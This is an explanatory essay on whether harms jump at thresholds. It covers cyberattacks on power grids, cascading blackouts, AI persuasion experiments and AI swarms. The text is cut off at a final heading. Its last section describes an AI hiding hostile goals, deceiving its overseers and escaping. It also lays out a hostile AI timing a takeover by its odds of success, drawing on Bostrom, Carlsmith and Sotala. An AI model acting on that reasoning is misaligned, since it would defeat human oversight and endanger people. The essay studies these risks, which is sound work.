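An intruder who takes over an office network can steal its data or lock its computers. If the network also controls machinery, the intruder may be able to stop a turbine or black out a town, and the harm then depends on the machinery and its operators as well as the intruder's skill. Such attacks can reach four levels: gaining access only, disrupting a service for a while, damaging equipment so badly that it needs replacing, and causing a national catastrophe. No known cyberattack on a power grid has caused a national catastrophe.

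### What real attacks have done

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power supplied by three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's group for sharing security information, reports that the attack affected up to 225,000 customers. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) gives outages of one to six hours. The attackers also disabled remote-control equipment, but the lines and transformers still worked, so crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. The control systems took far longer to recover than the supply. According to NDTV's *US Sophisticated Attackers Hacked Ukrainian Electric Grid*, the sites were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later.

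A year later attackers cut power to part of Kyiv by attacking a single high-voltage substation. Their malware was more advanced than the tools of 2015, yet the outage lasted only about an hour, and staff again restored power by hand. One component of the malware was apparently meant to disable protective equipment, which could have led to physical damage, but it did not work.

The damage from NotPetya, a data-destroying program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, was graded because it added up company by company. The program spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall some 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. Its ships and cranes were intact, and by working manually it still handled about 80% of its usual volume. Maersk was also lucky that a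 power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline before the malware could reach it, which preserved a copy of data it needed to rebuild its network.

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck Poland's energy sector solely to cause destruction. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes the results in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Grid operators lost contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. Even if all of them had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable. At a large plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers, the attackers had gained wide access to the network, but security software blocked their data-wiping program.

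The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. At about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still in the network, the operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity. SecurityWeek reports that, across the whole campaign, the attackers permanently damaged some control devices but caused no power cut.

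The plant's staff first blamed a contractor's engineers for the shutdown, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks. Operators elsewhere may have mistaken similar attacks for accidents, so the public record probably undercounts attacks that caused minor damage. That would make damage from attacks on infrastructure look more all-or-nothing than it is.

### How one failure becomes many

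A small failure in a power grid can grow into a large one without further action by the attacker. When a power line fails, the electricity it was carrying shifts at once to the remaining lines. If that overloads one of them, protective equipment disconnects it, and its load shifts too.

Suppose five identical power lines share a city's supply equally and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 75 MW and one fails, the other four carry 94 MW each and the city keeps its power. If two fail, the remaining three would have to carry 125 MW each, so they disconnect and the whole city loses power. On a hot day, when each line carries 85 MW, an attack that disables just one line is enough to black out the city, because the other four would have to carry 106 MW each.

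Grid operators try to run their systems so that no single failure can start a cascade. Real cascades are harder to follow than this one because the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away, and the grid may break into islands where supply no longer matches demand. Automatic systems then disconnect customers or generators to restore the balance.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which was not an attack, shows how fast a cascade can happen. The official investigation, summarised in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), found that the cascade spread through excess voltage. Some generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a back-and-forth flow that does no useful work but affects voltage. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, and more generators disconnected to avoid damage.

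At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 MW of generation in Granada. It lost another 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. According to the trade site Digital Substation, all electricity demand in Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW) then went unserved. The first three losses added up to about 6% of that demand.

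Automatic systems disconnected customers, but this could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to push the voltage up. Spain had other devices for absorbing reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand, and about 42% of that capacity was still unconnected when the cascade began. Manual control had worked for the Ukrainian companies, which had hours to act, but it was far too slow for a collapse that took seconds.

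Losing 2,010 MW would not normally black out two countries, but the grid was in an unusual state that day. Power and voltage had swung strongly beforehand, and there was little margin between Spain's permitted voltage and the level at which generators disconnect. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, and Digital Substation reports that power returned within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

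### Does a critical share of failures bring down the whole system?

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and those networks need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this mutual dependence with two networks in which every node relies on one partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network cuts others off from its main body, and those stop working. Their partners in the second network then fail, which cuts off more nodes there, and the failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

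For randomly connected networks with an average of $k$ links per node, the whole system collapses once the share of nodes that survive the initial attack falls below

$$p_c = \frac{2.4554}{k}.$$

A single network keeps its main body only if more than $1/k$ of its nodes survive, where $k$ is the average number of links per node. With four links per node, an attacker would have to remove 75% of the nodes in a single network to destroy its main body, but only about 39% of the nodes in one network of an interdependent pair. The table applies the paper's equations to this case.

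| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually to zero, while the pair drops from 37% to zero when the attacker removes another 1% of the nodes. The drop is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network and would be slightly more gradual in real ones.

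Korkali, Veneman and colleagues objected in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017) that power grids do not fail this way. Electricity flows according to the laws of physics, so failures do not spread from neighbour to neighbour. A power station that loses communications usually keeps running, though nobody can control it remotely, and communication equipment has backup batteries. Communications also help operators stop a cascade by cutting demand in the right places.

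"Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence" reports simulations in which nodes were knocked out at random in a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. As the initial damage increased, the probability that the grid could still serve at least half of its demand fell more gradually than in a simple model of contagion. Linking the grid more closely to a communication network made it more robust in two of the three versions tested. The exception was a version in which losing communications immediately shut down the power equipment as well, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

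The attack on Poland's wind and solar farms supports Korkali and colleagues on this point, because the farms kept generating after they lost communications. But they studied random failures, and an intruder can use the same control network that helps operators contain a failure to give harmful commands. Attackers did this when they cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 and when they stopped the turbine in Poland.

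With more realistic physics, the simulated Polish grid was much more fragile than the contagion model had implied. Korkali and colleagues add that the gradual decline may come from averaging over many abrupt collapses. If so, the odds of a large blackout rise smoothly with the initial damage, although any one grid either holds or fails suddenly. Real grids can therefore still collapse suddenly, though it is doubtful that they have a sharp threshold at a fixed share of nodes.

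### The sizes of blackouts

Records show blackouts of every size. If cascades either stopped at once or took down everything, there would be many tiny blackouts, some enormous ones and few in between. *Large blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) examined records from 1984 to 2006 and found strong support for a *power law*, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare, so very large ones are much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

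*Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) attributes the pattern to cascading, in which each failure weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Its examples include the August 2003 blackout, which cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the pattern to city sizes, which also follow a power law. When a grid breaks into islands, the number of people who lose power depends mostly on the largest city in the affected island. On this account, an ordinary cascade can cause a huge blackout, depending on where the grid breaks. An attacker can choose the location, so an attack might cut off far more people than an accident of the same electrical size.

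Either way, there is no gap between local outages and national ones, and small failures do some harm. The average damage, one of the three terms in expected harm, is much harder to estimate. If costs above some minimum follow a power law, their mean is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times that minimum. The mean is six times the minimum at $\alpha = 1.2$ and eleven times at $\alpha = 1.1$, so a small error in $\alpha$ can nearly double the estimated average. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), which uses records from five US utilities, points out that the mean is infinite if $\alpha$ is 1 or less and hard to estimate even when $\alpha$ is somewhat higher. The worst case can't be determined from records either. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) cautions that any extrapolation beyond the largest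 blackout so far is very uncertain.

### A scenario for a catastrophe

No cyberattack has caused a national blackout, so insurers have had to rely on hypothetical scenarios. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes an attack that destroys or damages 50 of the nearly 700 generators in the north-eastern United States. The grid becomes unstable, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. Lloyd's calls this an extreme event that "is not likely to occur" and says the report is not a prediction.

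The scenario has an explicit threshold. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) puts the region's peak demand at 194,000 MW and assumes that attackers must remove more than 18,000 MW, or about 9%, before an outage begins. Fifty generators would have to average at least 360 MW each to reach that figure. After that, the loss depends mainly on how long the outage lasts.

| Variant | Generators damaged | Weeks until 90% of power is back | Outage in full-region days | Loss to the US economy |
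|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 | 3.78 | $243 billion |
| Longer outage | 50 | 3 | 8.08 | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 | 13.83 | $1,024 billion |

The fourth column converts partial outages into the number of days the whole region would have to be dark to lose as much power. The attackers damage the same number of generators in the first two variants, but the loss more than doubles in the second because repairs take longer. The loss per full-region day changes little, from $64 billion to $67 billion and $74 billion. In this scenario, the harm jumps when the outage begins, then grows steadily each day it continues.

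Parts of New York City stay without power for up to two weeks because the power companies don't know what damaged the generators and are afraid to reconnect others. Attackers could therefore prolong an outage by hiding how they caused it, and faster investigation would reduce the harm even if repairs took just as long.

The scenario's details are open to doubt. Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report on the insurance implications* argues that the scenario essentially combines the 2003 blackout with Aurora, a weakness demonstrated in a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory. It also argues that Aurora is a physical gap in protection, not malware. If so, a company could close the gap with better protective hardware, however skilled the attackers are with software.

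The estimate of how often such an event would happen is weaker still. Lloyd's places the scenario within the one-in-200-year range that insurers must plan for. But the appendix's record of past blackouts includes a 2012 thunderstorm that supposedly removed 330,000 MW from one part of the region and cut off 153 million customers. That is far more power than the whole region uses at its peak and more customers than it has people. Someone probably entered a number of customers as megawatts. Return periods calculated from data with errors this large are unreliable.

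### From single sites to a whole grid

Because of the threshold, a modest improvement in AI agents' success rate at each site can greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that attackers try to disable 100 generators and must succeed at 50 or more to start the blackout. If the attempts are independent and each has a 40% chance of success, the attackers reach 50 about 3% of the time. At 50% per generator the chance is 54%, and at 60% it is 98%. Steady progress in AI agents like those that have learned to take over simulated networks could produce such a jump, even if each step raised the success rate per generator by only ten percentage points.

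Attacks on similar equipment are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If all 100 generators shared one flaw, and attackers had a 40% chance of being able to exploit it, they would disable all of them 40% of the time and none otherwise. The chance of a blackout would then be 40% instead of 3%, and it would rise in step with the attackers' skill. The Polish farms had this weakness to some degree, because, as CERT Polska notes, companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at many sites. Varied equipment and passwords protect a grid against weak attackers, but they also make the risk of a blackout jump more sharply if attackers become strong enough to beat most of the sites separately.

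### Restoration, manual control and spare equipment

The main jump on this route is between an attack's success and the damage it causes. Damage jumps when the grid has lost more than the remaining lines and generators can replace. That point changes with the weather, demand and the state of the equipment, so neither attackers nor defenders can be sure where it is. With more spare capacity, the grid can lose more before reaching it. Automatic disconnection can keep the failure from spreading across a border, as it did between Spain and France.

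Once a grid has passed that point, the harm depends on how quickly power is restored. If the equipment is intact, people can usually bring the power back within hours, provided they can operate it without the computers. A company that gives up its local staff and manual switches saves money but loses this protection, perhaps without noticing until an attack. An outage could then last two weeks instead of six hours because of a cost-saving decision unrelated to the attackers or their AI.

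Physical damage is more serious because some parts take a long time to replace. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a new one can take more than a year to arrive. Suppose a region keeps five spares, crews can install each within a month, and a new transformer takes 18 months. An attack that destroys five transformers would leave the region short by at most five transformer-months. Destroying a sixth would raise that maximum to 23. The spares make the smaller attack far less harmful, but they also create a second jump in harm, at the first transformer without a spare.

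## Does mass persuasion have a threshold?

Mass persuasion is the strongest candidate for a graded harm, because a campaign has slightly more effect with each additional mind it changes, and a message that fails with nine readers can still work on the tenth. Public opinion has no obvious equivalent to the spare capacity that lets a power grid lose a generator without any customer noticing. But changed opinions cause most of their harm through people's actions, and elections and social norms can both turn a small change in opinion into a large change in outcome.

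### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between these people and a control group. An effect of 10 points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

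The experiments separated several things that might make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
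| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

Persuasiveness rose steadily with model size, without a sudden jump. Each tenfold increase in computation added the same 1.6 points, so each further point took far more computation than the last. Post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, mattered more. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

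The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the person's mind the most, and used it to choose the reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A new training method can therefore produce at once a gain that would have come slowly from increasing model size. This is a jump between capability and steps, although such jumps have so far added only a few points.

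Personalisation had little effect, despite how much people worry about it. The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

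For single messages, the gains from size are smaller still. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25,982 participants and 720 messages on US politics written by 24 models. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. If so, persuasion may have had a modest threshold at the point where models learned to do this, but every leading model passed it years ago.

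*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which people talked with an AI model about the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, or a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. After three to five rounds of conversation, people's preferences had moved towards the side the model argued for, and by more than video advertisements usually move them. About a third of the effect remained over a month later. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign.

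### Better than experts, for a while

By 2026, AI models had become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not make them significantly more persuasive.

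The models' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than the coached debaters. So overtaking human experts was a move along the same scale, from roughly 8 points to 13, and did not involve any sudden new power over people's minds.

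Changing what people think is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to models about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Telling a model to give information about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who were already sympathetic.

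The effects also fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the conversations about political issues. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so the fading probably slows and leaves a small, lasting effect. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would add to it.

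The last of these trials ended in May 2026, so they do not cover models released since then. If persuasiveness keeps rising with model size, the newer models should be a little more persuasive, though changes in post-training could have a larger effect in either direction.

### From a survey to a population

These experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside a survey, voters have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

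A real campaign had almost the same result. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in 2026, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million undecided voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, replied. Chen and colleagues assume that a conversation persuades 5% of the people who have one. On that assumption, the Wisconsin conversations gained Taylor about 500 votes, though the texts may also have swayed some people who did not reply.

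Reach also varies much more than persuasiveness does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. A better model might raise the 5% to 7%, but a better way of getting people to reply could have a much larger effect.

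Chen and colleagues estimate that winning a vote by chatbot costs between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey is assumed to survive in real life. The median answer from the 12 experts they asked was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, and made no reduction for chatbots. With the median answer, advertisements cost about $7 a vote, roughly seven to ten times cheaper than chatbots. It is therefore doubtful that chatbots were the cheaper option in 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots have since overtaken human persuasion in surveys, but this change alone would not close a gap of this size.

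A persuasive campaign also meets opposition, and if both sides use AI equally well, much of the effect cancels out. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that let AI hold text conversations with voters, sometimes thousands a day. According to OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), some practitioners expect this to revolutionise campaigning, while others think that political texts are annoying and that AI won't improve them. The title of one study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, suggests that voters may also discount a chatbot they distrust.

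The limits on reach matter less when voters start the conversation. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans now ask chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots get facts about voting wrong and sometimes recommend candidates. Nobody has to buy these voters' attention, and no rival can reply in the same conversation. If a popular chatbot leaned slightly towards one party, whether by accident or by its developer's choice, it would push many people in the same direction at once.

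### When changed opinions change a result

Suppose a campaign reaches 20% of voters and persuades 3% of them to switch to the candidate it supports. That is 0.6% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin shifts by 1.2 percentage points. The winner changes only if the campaign's candidate would otherwise have lost by less than that. A candidate who would have lost by 2 points still loses, but by 0.8 points.

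The result is different across many races. Suppose the same party would lose 500 races by margins spread evenly between 0 and 40 points, and the campaign reaches 20% of voters in each.

| Reached voters who switch | Shift in margin | A race lost by 2 points | Results changed, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | still lost | 5 |
| 3% | 1.2 points | still lost | 15 |
| 6% | 2.4 points | won | 30 |
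| 10% | 4.0 points | won | 50 |

Each election result is all-or-nothing, but the number of changed results rises in proportion to the share of voters who switch. If nobody can predict the margin of a single race, the chance of changing its result rises gradually in the same way.

The example assumes that the chatbot reaches a very large share of voters. If only 1% of voters talk to it, as in Wisconsin, and 3% of those switch, the margin shifts by 0.06 points and the campaign changes fewer than one of the 500 results. Bringing out a supporter who would have stayed at home moves the margin about half as far as converting an opponent, because it adds a vote to one side without taking one from the other. The petition experiments suggest that AI may be better at this kind of mobilisation.

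There is a second threshold when the races are for seats in a legislature. If the party needs 20 more seats for a majority, it gets them when 4% of the reached voters switch, which shifts the margin by 1.6 points. Each of the first 19 seats adds a little influence, but the twentieth gives the party control of the legislature and perhaps of the government. The damage therefore jumps with the twentieth seat, even if gradual gains in AI persuasiveness are what bring the party to that point.

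Such a change would be hard to notice because close elections are common and a shift of 1.2 points is small compared with ordinary swings and polling errors. People usually have time to react to harm that rises gradually, but only if they can see it rising. Investigators could find the fake accounts or the misleading texts and still be unable to say whether these had changed the result.

### Tipping points in groups

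Social norms may contain another threshold, because people often follow a norm only as long as they expect others to. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a face, and both partners typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one.

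In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the end an average of 6% of the others had adopted the new name. In the other five they made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the tipping point in this game lay between 21% and 25%.

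These groups had a threshold, but there are good reasons to doubt that political opinions have the same one. People in the game earned money for matching their partners, while voters earn nothing for choosing the same candidate as their neighbours, and their ballots are secret. People also care more about politics than about the name of a face. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be a universal figure, and earlier theories put the tipping point anywhere between 10% and 40%. The result applies best to behaviour that depends on what others do, such as whether people on a forum tolerate abuse or dare to voice an unpopular view.

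AI could supply the committed minority. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) mainly warns about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to the replies they get. Such accounts could enter many communities and make a fringe view look like the majority opinion. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because their accounts behaved alike, but AI can give each account its own style and schedule.

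To make up a quarter of a group, fake accounts need to number one for every three real people. A forum with 300 real members would need 100, which is easy, but a country of 60 million would need 20 million. Fewer could be enough if they posted more often than real people, because members mostly see posts, not membership lists. Either way, a swarm would probably tip some small groups long before it could tip a nation. Each group might change suddenly while the number of changed groups rose gradually, as with the elections.

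Tipping could still spread between separate groups if each community that tips makes its neighbours more likely to follow, much as failures cascade through a power grid. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins. They present this and their other routes to harm as conditional claims, and the record so far gives some reason for caution. In Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. Even so, a faster and cheaper operation would not automatically get more people to pay attention.

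Some of the harms they describe need no tipping point. A swarm could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, and each person it drives out is a loss even if the others stay. It could also fill the web with false stories to get them into chatbots' training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already seems to be doing this, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. This would get around the problem of reach, because people would get the stories from chatbots they already use.

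### Is persuasion catastrophic on its own?

Two leading AI companies gave different answers in 2025. OpenAI's original framework for severe risks tracked persuasion alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April, tracks three kinds of capability but not persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including investigating misuse and limiting the use of its tools in political campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer test models for this risk before releasing them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

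According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion can be measured, as the experiments show, but it fits the other criteria less well, since propaganda is old and the effect of a conversation mostly disappears within months. There is also a reasonable argument for relying on monitoring after release. Tests before release measure how persuasive a model is, but the damage depends largely on how many people it reaches, which nobody can observe until it is in use. If the harm is gradual, early misuse should be fairly minor and leave time to respond.

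This argument is weaker for models that anyone can download. A company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, and the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B show that a small model can become about as persuasive as a leading model of the previous year. The early harm may also be invisible, because a company that bans accounts can't tell how many votes they changed. The fading of opinions is only partly reassuring, because an election result lasts for years even if voters change their minds soon afterward.

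Whether persuasion is catastrophic on its own depends partly on where one draws the boundary between persuasion and the actions it leads to, since opinions alone kill nobody. In the most extreme case that Schroeder and colleagues describe, swarms spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that the public accepts emergency rule. Even then, a government has to postpone the election, and officials and police have to comply. These steps may become easy once enough people agree, but the outcome still depends heavily on how strong the institutions were beforehand. Google DeepMind's position seems sensible if persuasion can make other disasters more likely, even if it would rarely cause one alone.

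Some other routes depend on persuading particular people, so the average effect on a population is a poor guide to whether they succeed. A criminal may need only one employee to reveal a password. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with the wrong goals could influence the people who are supposed to check them. Suppose a persuader has a 30% chance of convincing each of five officials. If any one of them can grant what the persuader wants, the chance of success is 83%. If all five must agree, it is 0.24%. Doubling the chance with each official to 60% raises these figures to 99% and 7.8%. Requiring several people to agree therefore protects strongly against a mediocre persuader but less well against a good one, and less well still if the officials tend to fall for the same argument.

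## Must an AI takeover succeed completely to do harm?

An AI system trying to seize power could choose when to act, unlike a virus or an overloaded power line. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if an AI system gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Nobody could then stop the system or undo what it did. If it attacked shortly before reaching that point, people might still shut it down.

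Bostrom argued that a capable system with hostile aims would behave well while it was weak, because it would understand that people keep and expand systems that behave well. It would turn on them only when it expected to win, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. If he is right, people will see hardly any harm from such a system until it is too late to prevent the rest, so takeover is close to all-or-nothing.

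### Choosing when to act

The threshold on this route is partly a result of the system's own choice. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, a failed attempt is worth 0, and holding off for now is worth $b$. If an attempt today would succeed with probability $p$, the system does better by attempting it when

$$p > b.$$

An AI system may delay a takeover attempt because a later one could be more likely to succeed. Suppose an attempt would have a 20% chance of success today and a 60% chance next year, but there is a 30% risk that people will replace the system before then. Waiting gives it a 42% chance of success (0.7 × 0.6), so it waits. If the risk of replacement were 70%, waiting would give it only an 18% chance, and it would act now even though it would probably fail.

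How much warning people get also depends on $b$. If systems act as soon as their chance of success passes 5%, about 19 attempts fail for each one that succeeds. If they wait for 80%, one fails for every four that succeed. Even if AI improves equally smoothly in both cases, people could see years of alarming failures in the first and almost none in the second.

This reasoning applies only to a system that has lasting goals beyond its current task and can judge its odds of success. A system that overestimates those odds will act too early, even if it is patient.

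*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a less dramatic version of the argument. Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, so developers should get some "warning shots". More capable systems can better predict what people will notice, so the warnings may become rarer even if no one has fixed the underlying problem. Developers could cause this by accident, since penalising a system for the lies they detect may teach it to tell only lies they won't detect. Carlsmith adds that the understanding that makes power attractive to a system may be close to the understanding it needs to avoid getting caught. If so, the period when systems seek power but still get caught could be very short, even if AI in general progresses gradually.

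Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, drew a more hopeful conclusion from gradual progress. He argued that if AI systems tend to develop dangerous goals, people should notice well before the problem becomes catastrophic, and they presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same frightening way. The disagreement is about whether people will see signs of bad goals before AI systems become skilled enough to hide them.

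### What a takeover is supposed to require

Carlsmith starts with three properties of the AI system. It must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. It must make and carry out plans, and it must understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates these conditions as high capability, goals that persist over long periods, and awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use.

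The system then needs an opportunity to act, which it could get by being put to work or by escaping. It has to stay hidden or survive attempts to stop it, obtain computing power and other resources, overcome any remaining opposition, and keep the power it has gained. Carlsmith stresses that intelligence does not guarantee any of this. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations with good technology, including other AI systems that work for them. To improve itself, it may need computing power it does not have or experiments that cannot be hurried.

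Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. An AI project that produced more than half of the world's output would probably have a decisive advantage without having to fight. But people have gained control of countries from much weaker positions. Hitler took over Germany mainly through its political system, long before he commanded its economy.

### Catastrophe without domination

In 2018 Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risks, challenged the assumption that a dangerous system would need a decisive advantage. Sotala defined a *major strategic advantage* as one large enough to threaten a catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths. A system could have that much power without any prospect of ruling the world. Exceptional ability in a single area, such as cyber or biological warfare, might be enough, though how much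 ability the system needed would depend on the defences against it.

Sotala also doubted that a system would always wait. If several AI systems have hostile aims, each risks losing its chance to another that moves first. This lowers $b$, so a system may reasonably gamble on a small chance of success. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many moderately capable systems reason this way, and society suffers a series of catastrophic attacks before people contain them. A system might also fight for something less than domination, such as enough independence to protect itself from a more powerful rival.

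On this account, several of the steps that a takeover is supposed to require are optional. A system does not need to escape if its owners release it for profit, out of ideology, or because they trust it. It might not need formal authority either. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, managers might be afraid to overrule it, and the adviser would in effect be running the company.

Sotala's argument is a good reply to the claim that anything short of a complete takeover is harmless, but it doesn't show that harm increases gradually. Killing ten million people probably requires its own chain of successful steps, so Sotala has in effect added a second threshold below Bostrom's. This lower threshold still matters a great deal, because a system may pass it even if it never reaches the higher one. A catastrophe could also make the higher threshold easier to reach, since a world in turmoil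 is worse at coordinating against the next system.

### What a 5% estimate measures

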